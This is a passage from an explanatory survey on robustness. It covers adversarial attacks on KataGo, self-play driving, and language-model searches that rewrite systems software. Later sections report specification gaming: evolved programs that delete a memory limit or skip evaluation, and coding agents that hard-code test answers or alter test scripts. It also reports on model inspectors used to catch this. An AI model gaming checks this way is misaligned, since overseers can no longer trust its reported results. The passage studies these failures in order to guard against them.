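The attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report that the attacker won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo using 4,096 *visits*. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and they put the threshold for superhuman play at 64. The attack still worked when KataGo used up to ten million visits.

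The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by drawing it into building a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A member of the original research team learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. A novice can quickly learn to defend against it.

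Self-play had not exposed the weakness, presumably because copies of KataGo almost never played this way against each other. Like design A in the opening table, KataGo was excellent against the opponent it trained against and very poor against another.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues studied three defences and trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's wins | KataGo's visits per move |
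|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 97% | 4,096 |
| Training on known positions, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same version | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Training on known positions, May 2024 version | Another ring attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
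| The same | The same | 4% | 4,096 |
| A different kind of neural network | Adapted ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting some of the program's self-play games from positions that contained the dangerous rings. The share of these games was 0.08 per cent at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. The resulting program defended well against the original attacker, but adapted attackers found rings of other shapes that it misjudged.

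One attacker found a different weakness. It induced KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. In February 2024, the developer added examples of this attack and of a newer ring attack to the training. Another attacker still won 56 per cent of its games against the May version, even though KataGo used a very large search.

The second defence was automated. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker until it could beat KataGo, then trained KataGo until it could beat the attacker, and repeated this nine times. About 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker, and the rest were self-play. The final program still beat all the earlier attackers, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to keeping games from every previous round in the training data.

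The last attacker nevertheless won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker without access to the intermediate versions, using less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defended program's training. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence did make KataGo harder to attack.

The third defence changed the structure of the network. KataGo normally uses a *convolutional* network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might cause it to misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a *transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With a large search, it played at the level of top professionals, but an attacker adapted to it won 78 per cent of games. Even the original attacker, which had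 never played against this kind of program, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits.

The result makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause, though a much deeper transformer or some other design might still do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way does little to make a program explore unusual positions. They list league training among the promising alternatives, but did not test their explanation by training a comparable program that way.

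Their attackers also had advantages that a real opponent might lack. They could play as many games as they needed against an unchanging copy of the program and consult its network throughout. Few people outside a weapon's development team would have such access, though an enemy who obtained the weapon or its software might. Keeping a design secret makes it harder to search for attacks, but a successful tactic can spread without the software. A human expert could reproduce several of the new attacks by hand.

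### Self-play on the road

Self-play appears more successful in driving, where other road users rarely try to defeat the car. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described Gigaflow, a system that trained drivers through very large amounts of simulated traffic, all on artificial maps. *TerraZero* (2026) credits Gigaflow with producing drivers robust to changed conditions by combining self-play with randomised simulation.

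According to *SHRED* (2026), vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in Gigaflow share one policy, and most of the variety in their behavior comes from extra inputs to it. These inputs can, for example, change how much weight an agent gives to speed or comfort, so a single neural network can produce many different drivers. All the agents, including the pedestrians, still move according to the same equations, which limits how realistic the variety can be.

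Researchers tested Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, driving benchmarks it had not trained on. Its success there is better evidence of transfer than a high score in its own simulator. These results don't show how much the varied opponents contributed, because Gigaflow also varied the roads and other conditions and trained on a huge scale.

Self-play alone does not guarantee results as good as Gigaflow's. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to build on the method, training drivers on a map of one city, Tartu in Estonia, with similar variation in rewards. These drivers performed worse than Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. In the paper's own scenarios, they could choose the correct lane and cross junctions without colliding, but they ignored stop signs and gamed the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights. A wider range of opponents would not necessarily correct this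 last fault, which is specification gaming.

The Tartu drivers also relied too much on other cars to cooperate. If every car in training uses the same policy, a driver can learn to pull out because the others will brake. Remy's data senders had a similar problem when they shared a link with ordinary TCP instead of copies of themselves. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this kind of mismatch with human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads. It tries to reduce the mismatch by rewarding drivers for staying close to a model of human driving.

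Varying the roads may matter as much as varying the drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares drivers trained on different numbers of maps. The figures below are for drivers trained without human data and tested in one of the study's two kinds of traffic.

| Maps used in self-play | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% |
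| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

Most of the improvement had come by 1,000 maps. The small rise in at-fault collisions at 50,000 maps is within the margin of error. Thirty minutes of human driving data also helped, reducing at-fault collisions from 42.8 to 33.1 per cent with 10 maps and from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent with 100. Three hours of data helped less than thirty minutes in both cases, for no obvious reason. In these tests, increasing the number of maps from 100 to 1,000 helped far more than adding either amount of human data.

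If engineers know where a system will be used, they can avoid some of the need for transfer. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes adapting a driving policy to a new city through self-play on that city's map. This resembles retuning a racing drone for a new track, but the behaviour of local drivers still comes from the simulator.

### When the opponent can respond

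The outcomes in Go and driving differ largely because of what the opponent can do after training ends. Every KataGo defence that trained on known attacks worked well against those attacks, but failed when someone ran a new search for attacks on the finished program. Traffic in a driving benchmark may be unfamiliar and difficult, but nobody has optimised it against a particular car. Gigaflow's results therefore don't show that it would resist a driver trained to make it crash.

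Results also depend on what share of the possible cases training or testing covers. A sorting network has few enough inputs for an engineer to check them all, and a few levels of training partners removed most of the loss in laser tag. In Go, nine rounds of attack covered only a small part of the possible positions. The program learned to handle the examples it had seen and similar ones, but not the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured, and small changes to the stones inside a ring were enough to mislead it again.

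Including hostile targets when tuning a torpedo would probably protect it against those targets' tactics and close variations. To test how far this protection extends, engineers can freeze the finished design and train a new target against it, from a different starting point and without using any opponent from the tuning. They should record how often the new target wins and how much computing it needs, since the KataGo defences mainly increased the computing needed for an attack.

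## Algorithms rewritten by language models against a simulator

Nearly all the optimisers described so far changed numbers in a structure that people had chosen, such as the gains of a controller or the weights of a neural network. In the Stanford congestion-control project, a language model rewrote the program itself. Researchers now use the same method on schedulers, load balancers and other software that manages computers. It can produce large improvements for a few dollars, but it gives the optimiser many more ways to raise a score without improving the design.

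### From a few numbers to any program

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, describe the general form of the loop in *Barbarians at the Gate*. This is a different Cheng from the one who tuned drones.

1. A program writes a prompt that contains the problem, the current code and some earlier attempts with their scores.
2. A language model edits the code or writes a new version.
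3. An evaluator runs the new version on a fixed set of *workloads*, the jobs or data that the system has to handle, and gives it a score.
4. The program stores the code, the score and any error messages.
5. A selector picks earlier versions for the next prompt, usually a mixture of high scorers and unusual designs.

The evaluator is usually a simulator, because it runs much faster than the real system and its code is short enough for the language model to read.

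Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known program of this kind. In 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had written a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It said that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide, and that measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. This would be strong evidence of transfer, since few of the cases in earlier sections include measurements from everyday use. But Google owns the data centres, the simulator and the measurements, so outsiders cannot check the result independently.

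A program can vary in far more ways than a set of gains. For a controller with twelve gains, the earlier guarantee on selection bias required about 310 scenarios. For a program of 10,000 characters, with 100 possible symbols in each position, the number of possible programs $K$ gives $\ln K = 10{,}000 \ln 100 \approx 46{,}000$. The same guarantee would require about 465,000 scenarios, and some of the projects described below used ten or fewer.

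The guarantee is far too pessimistic here, because almost none of those strings of characters are working programs and a language model proposes only plausible ones. Still, the design space is no longer small enough to protect the result, so protection has to come from the model's tendency to write sensible code, from people reading that code, and from the evaluator. The Berkeley researchers say they easily understood all the programs their searches produced, whereas evolved neural networks are hard to understand.

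### Ten problems from published research

The October study used one search program, OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) extended the work to three search programs, two language models and ten problems. Most of the problems already had a published solution by human experts. Each search ran for 100 rounds and cost at most $30, and the researchers repeated every search three times. The table compares the human design with the best average that any combination of search program and language model achieved.

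| Problem | Better scores are | Human design | Best average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Higher | 0.822 | 0.954 |
| Copying data between clouds | Lower | 626 | 690 |
| Balancing load inside an AI model | Higher | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Placing AI models on processors | Higher | 21.9 | 26.3 |
| Reordering tables for AI queries | Higher | 0.692 | 0.729 |
| Scheduling database transactions | Higher | 2,725 | 4,239 |
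| Using cheap cloud machines, one region | Lower | 101.7 | 95.7 |
| Using cheap cloud machines, several regions | Lower | 92.3 | 79.5 |
| Organising a team of AI agents | Higher | 0.380 | 0.333 |
| Congestion control in a data centre | Higher | 69.0 | 115.2 |

The searches beat the human design on eight problems and failed on two. Their best plan for copying data cost about 10 per cent more than the published one.

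The comparison favours the searches, because each figure in the last column is the best of six combinations, chosen after the results were known. With cheap machines in one region, only one of the three search programs beat the human design, and the other two did worse than it with both language models. The headline results can be even more selective. The December study reports a load balancer that runs 13 times faster than a company's private version, taking 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5. But the search program that found it averaged 0.118 and 0.120 with the two language models, slightly below the human score of 0.127, so the fast version probably came from an unusually good run.

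Few of the tests could detect overfitting. For most problems, Cheng and colleagues describe only the workloads that also guided the search: ten cloud layouts for copying data, five recorded workloads for transactions, and five data sets for the table queries.

The data-centre problem had only one kind of traffic, in which ten senders started transmitting at almost the same moment to a receiver that was already busy. The best program cut the average queue by 49 per cent with nearly the same throughput, mainly by making every new sender start at a tenth of full speed. This is sensible for ten simultaneous senders, but a lone sender on an idle network would presumably lose time by starting so slowly, and the score never included that case. The Remy tables had a similar weakness when the number of senders differed from the number used in tuning.

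Holding back workloads for testing also doesn't help if the language model has already seen the answer. In transaction scheduling, when the scheduler had to decide quickly and with limited information, the search began with a random schedule and arrived at the best published method, but did not improve on it. Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably read the paper that introduced the method. The large gain in the table appears to come from an easier version, in which the scheduler sees the whole batch in advance. The researchers knew of no published solution to that version, so the model is less likely to have copied one.

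### Cheap machines that can disappear

Cloud companies sell spare machines, called *spot instances*, for 60 to 90 per cent less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. A customer with a deadline has to decide when to use a spot instance, when to wait for one and when to pay full price. The published rule, Uniform Progress, compares the work done so far with

$$\text{expected progress} = \text{time elapsed} \times \frac{\text{length of job}}{\text{time allowed}}.$$

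A 10-hour job with a 20-hour deadline should have four hours of work done after eight hours. If the job is behind, the rule uses a spot instance when one is available and a full-price instance otherwise.

The best evolved program also records how long spot instances have been lasting. It ignores short-lived ones, waits longer when availability is improving, and switches to a full-price machine when the deadline is close. According to the paper's main text, it saved 6 per cent on average compared with Uniform Progress and up to 35 per cent on single recordings, but the paper's summary table gives 7 and 16 per cent. The average costs in the table above imply a saving of about 6 per cent.

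A program that learns from past availability could easily overfit to the pattern it was tuned on. Cheng and colleagues say that tuning on a single availability pattern made results worse on unseen workloads, and that more diverse recordings reduced the problem. However, the appendix they cite describes a different experiment. They put 30 per cent of the recordings in a training set and kept the rest for testing, then compared a program tuned on 3 per cent of the training set with one tuned on all of it. The two sets of curves had similar shapes, and the evolved program, Uniform Progress and a simpler rule ranked in the same order in both. The appendix gives no figure for any loss in performance from tuning on fewer recordings.

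The published data don't support the claim, though it is plausible and agrees with the results for drones and congestion control. If anything, the appendix suggests that a small sample was nearly enough for this problem. A small sample may still contain varied patterns, so the experiment doesn't test what happens with only one pattern.

A second experiment on the same problem varied how much detail the language model received about each result. The search reduced cost by 7.7 per cent when the model received only the overall cost, 13.0 per cent when it received details of the five worst scenarios, and 10.2 per cent when it received a full breakdown of every recording. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop from 13.0 to 10.2 per cent to overfitting. It could also be chance, because the paper gives only one figure for each level of detail, and repeated searches on this problem with one of the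 search programs varied by about 4 per cent.

### Programs that avoid the work

Overfitting was not the only way to a misleading score. Several searches found programs that did well by specification gaming.

- In the load-balancing problem, an AI model consists of many specialised parts, called experts, and the program spreads them over several processors. One candidate achieved a very even load by giving no weight at all to 97 per cent of the experts.
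- When copying data between clouds, a candidate reduced the cost by 90 per cent by not sending some of the data.
- When placing models on processors, a candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. This caused an error, which the candidate's own code caught and ignored, so the limit no longer applied.
- In the problem with a team of AI agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and scored well without doing the whole task.

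Such a fault also undid real progress in the team of agents that write software together. The evaluator took points off for each failure it found in their teamwork, including failures of verification. Two rounds of redesign raised the share of programming tasks completed from 40 to 47 and then to 53 per cent. In a third round, the search could also change which agents were in the team. It removed the agent that verified the work, because a team without verification loses no points for verification failures, and the completion rate fell to 30 per cent.

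Based on these cases, Cheng and colleagues recommend that the evaluator combine separate measures of correctness, efficiency and robustness, include tests designed to break the program, and use a separate validation set. They also recommend penalizing long programs to discourage hard-coded answers, and taking the median of several runs when results vary. Their most specific recommendation is to let the language model edit only marked sections of the code, because the worst exploits appeared when it could rewrite whole files. For instance, the memory limit can be kept outside the marked sections so that the model can't delete it.

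Restricting edits is a safeguard that is easy to apply and understand, and it restores some of the protection of a hand-designed structure. But it can't stop an exploit inside the section the model is allowed to change. Fixing the load balancer took a new rule that every expert must have at least one copy, which somebody had to think of after seeing the failure. Tight limits also rule out designs that need a new structure, so the researchers suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites later, after removing any code the search doesn't need.

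### Judging a recommendation from a flawed simulator

All of this advice assumes that the simulator is accurate for programs that don't exploit its flaws. Simulators always leave something out, and the omission may or may not change which design is best. Suppose a simulator ignores the time data spends waiting for a shared network connection. It predicts a delay of 100 ms for design A and 110 ms for design B, so A looks better. If a light workload adds 5 ms to A and 8 ms to B, both predictions are wrong but A is still better. If a heavy workload adds 40 ms to A and 10 ms to B, then B is better, at 120 ms against 140 ms.

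Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested whether language models can tell these situations apart. They took a simulator of the computers that answer requests to a language model, treated it as correct, and made copies with one deliberate flaw each. One copy gave each pair of processors its own network link, although in the specification they share one. Another counted only part of the work the system saves by reusing earlier results.

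The test has 58 problems in 29 pairs. In each problem, a language model must choose the best of four designs for a given workload. The two problems in a pair have different workloads but the same designs, the same simulator flaw and the same recommendation from the flawed simulator. The recommended design is also the best one in the correct simulator for one workload, but not for the other. The language model can read the system's specification and the flawed simulator's code and predictions, but it isn't told that anything is wrong. After it chooses, it is asked to review its choice and name any flaw that matters.

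If $U$ is the percentage of correct choices where the recommendation is right, and $O$ the percentage where it is wrong, the two scores are

$$J = \frac{U + O}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{U - O}{2}.$$

$J$ measures judgement and $D$ measures bias. A model that always follows the simulator gets $U = 100$ and $O = 0$, so $J$ is 50 and $D$ is +50. A model that always distrusts the simulator scores no higher on $J$. To solve a pair, a model has to reject the recommendation on one workload and keep it on the other, so the number of pairs solved is the most demanding measure. Hwang and colleagues ran every problem three times, giving 87 attempts at a pair. The table shows final choices for eight of the thirteen models.

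| Model | Recommendation right ($U$) | Recommendation wrong ($O$) | $J$ | Pairs solved, of 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 95 | 79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 86 | 65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 67 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 66 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 39% | 63 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 45% | 63 | 30 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100% | 2% | 51 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 49 | 0 |
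| Always follow the simulator | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 |

Only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did well on both kinds of problem. The other eleven models, including the five not shown, solved fewer than half of the pairs. With the correct simulator, every model except Grok 4.7 scored at least 97, so the problems were not too hard to understand. Without a simulator, all thirteen models scored between 20 and 37, and guessing would score 25.

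Failing to spot the flaw explains only some of the errors. Across all thirteen models, 319 of the 1,238 answers that identified the flaw, about a quarter, still chose the wrong design. Of these, 190 kept a recommendation that the flaw had made invalid, 102 abandoned a valid one, and 27 rejected a bad recommendation but picked another wrong design. To choose correctly, a model has to work out how much the flaw changes each design's result on that workload, since an error that adds the same delay to every design does not affect the comparison.

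Hwang and colleagues told three models to check the simulator's code against the specification before choosing, but this had limited benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the flaw in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112. It solved 59 of the problems with a wrong recommendation, up from 34, but only 60 of those with a right one, down from 76. Some of the change may have occurred because the instruction made the model suspect a mismatch, rather than because it read the code more carefully.

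Seeing the simulator's output could also lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 when it could read the flawed simulator's code and settings but not its results. Adding detailed records of the simulated runs lowered the score to 47. On problems where the simulator was wrong, the model then chose the design the simulator rated best 69 times out of 87, up from 31 without the records. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with the code alone (89) than with everything (86).

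These figures don't measure how often real simulators mislead. Half of the problems had a wrong recommendation by design, and the researchers removed any problem whose files lacked enough evidence to find the right answer. An engineer with a real simulator may have no specification that reveals the flaw. The correct simulator is also only a model, and the study includes no case in which a language model improved a real system by overruling a simulator. The study covers only one kind of system, so the language models may rank differently on others.

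### Coding agents and hidden tests

A *coding agent* is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs by itself. It has more opportunities to cheat than a model that only returns a piece of code, because it may be able to edit the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how often agents cheat on 154 difficult problems from programming contests. Each agent had a folder with the problem, most of the test cases and the script that runs them. The researchers held back up to ten test cases.

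Three commercial agents (Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro) rarely cheated in clear ways on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex wrote expected answers directly into its program once, Claude Code did so three times, and Gemini CLI altered the test script once. Claude Code also submitted 30 partial solutions, such as programs that solve small inputs properly but return a fixed answer for large ones.

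The other nine problems had faulty tests, which either accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, the agents hard-coded the expected answers four, three and two times. Nine problems are too few to estimate exact rates, but the difference is large and easy to explain, since an agent sometimes could not pass honestly. Fixing faulty tests may therefore prevent more cheating than checking for it afterwards.

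Held-out tests were a weak detector of cheating and partial solutions. Fourteen submissions showed the suspicious pattern of passing the visible tests but failing the held-out ones. Seven of these were cheats and three were partial solutions, but four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial solutions, all from Claude Code, passed both sets of tests because the held-out cases came from the same poorly varied collection as the visible ones. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so examining only successful submissions would have missed them.

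### A second model as inspector

Gabor and colleagues had better results when they used a language model to judge, from the problem and the submitted program, whether the program was a genuine attempt. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. But the known cases came mainly from submissions that a model judge or another automatic check had already flagged, so cheating that escaped every check would not count as a miss. Contest programs are also short, and the researchers cite work in which model judges did substantially worse on larger software projects.

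METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides a more realistic estimate. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found that GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs on its tasks, and that GPT-5 as a judge missed 16.7 per cent of cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest runs. At those rates, the judge would catch about 19 of the roughly 23 cases of cheating in 1,000 runs and wrongly flag about 45 honest runs.

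In an optimisation loop, false alarms matter less than misses. Discarding 45 legitimate candidates wastes some computing, but the search can generate more. A missed exploit with an inflated score ranks first and becomes the parent of later versions. Using the judge's verdict to decide which programs survive also favours cheating programs that it fails to detect, just as Ofria's test favoured organisms that stopped copying themselves while being tested.

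*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a program that uses coding agents to write candidates. As part of the search loop, a second agent reads each candidate after scoring and rejects any that exploit the evaluator. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best known results are about 2.636.

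The inspector rejected 7.8 per cent of candidates from a strong model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in one set-up and 16.6 per cent in another. It rejected none from a cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The paper concludes that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because it comes from two models, one task and two runs of each set-up, and nobody measured the inspector's accuracy. *EvilGenie* found no clear trend over time across developers, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the more capable ones cheated less.

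The inspector did not lead to better designs either. Without it, some candidates from the strong model reported a sum of more than ten billion. After the researchers excluded scores above 3, the best result from those runs was 2.63599, the same as with the inspector. The cheaper model did slightly better without the inspector. Inspection used part of a fixed budget, so with other settings equal, the strong model produced 338 candidates with the inspector and 452 without it. Ishibashi and colleagues say that detection improved the strong model's results, but their table doesn't show this. The scores were also so close to the best known that the task may have left too little room for an improvement to appear.

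The cut-off worked because geometry limits the true answer. Circles that don't overlap can't cover more than the whole square, so $\pi \sum r_i^2 \le 1$, and therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26 \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

Any score above 2.88 must be false, but a false score of 2.7 would still pass that test. A separate program that the agent can't edit could catch it by checking the 26 positions and radii for overlaps. Few engineering problems allow such a complete check, but many have hard limits of this kind. For example, a network can't deliver more data than its links can carry, and a copying plan that leaves data behind has failed even if it is cheap.

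To address errors in the simulator, Cheng and colleagues recommend a series of evaluators, from a quick estimate through increasingly detailed simulators and emulation to the real system. Only candidates that do well at one stage go on to the next, which limits the number of demanding tests. The later stages have to stay independent of the search. In some recent database research, language models revise the simulator as well as the algorithm, and Hwang and colleagues point out that judging such work requires a reference that doesn't change with it. Without one, a score could rise because the algorithm has improved or because the revised simulator gives the same algorithm a higher score.
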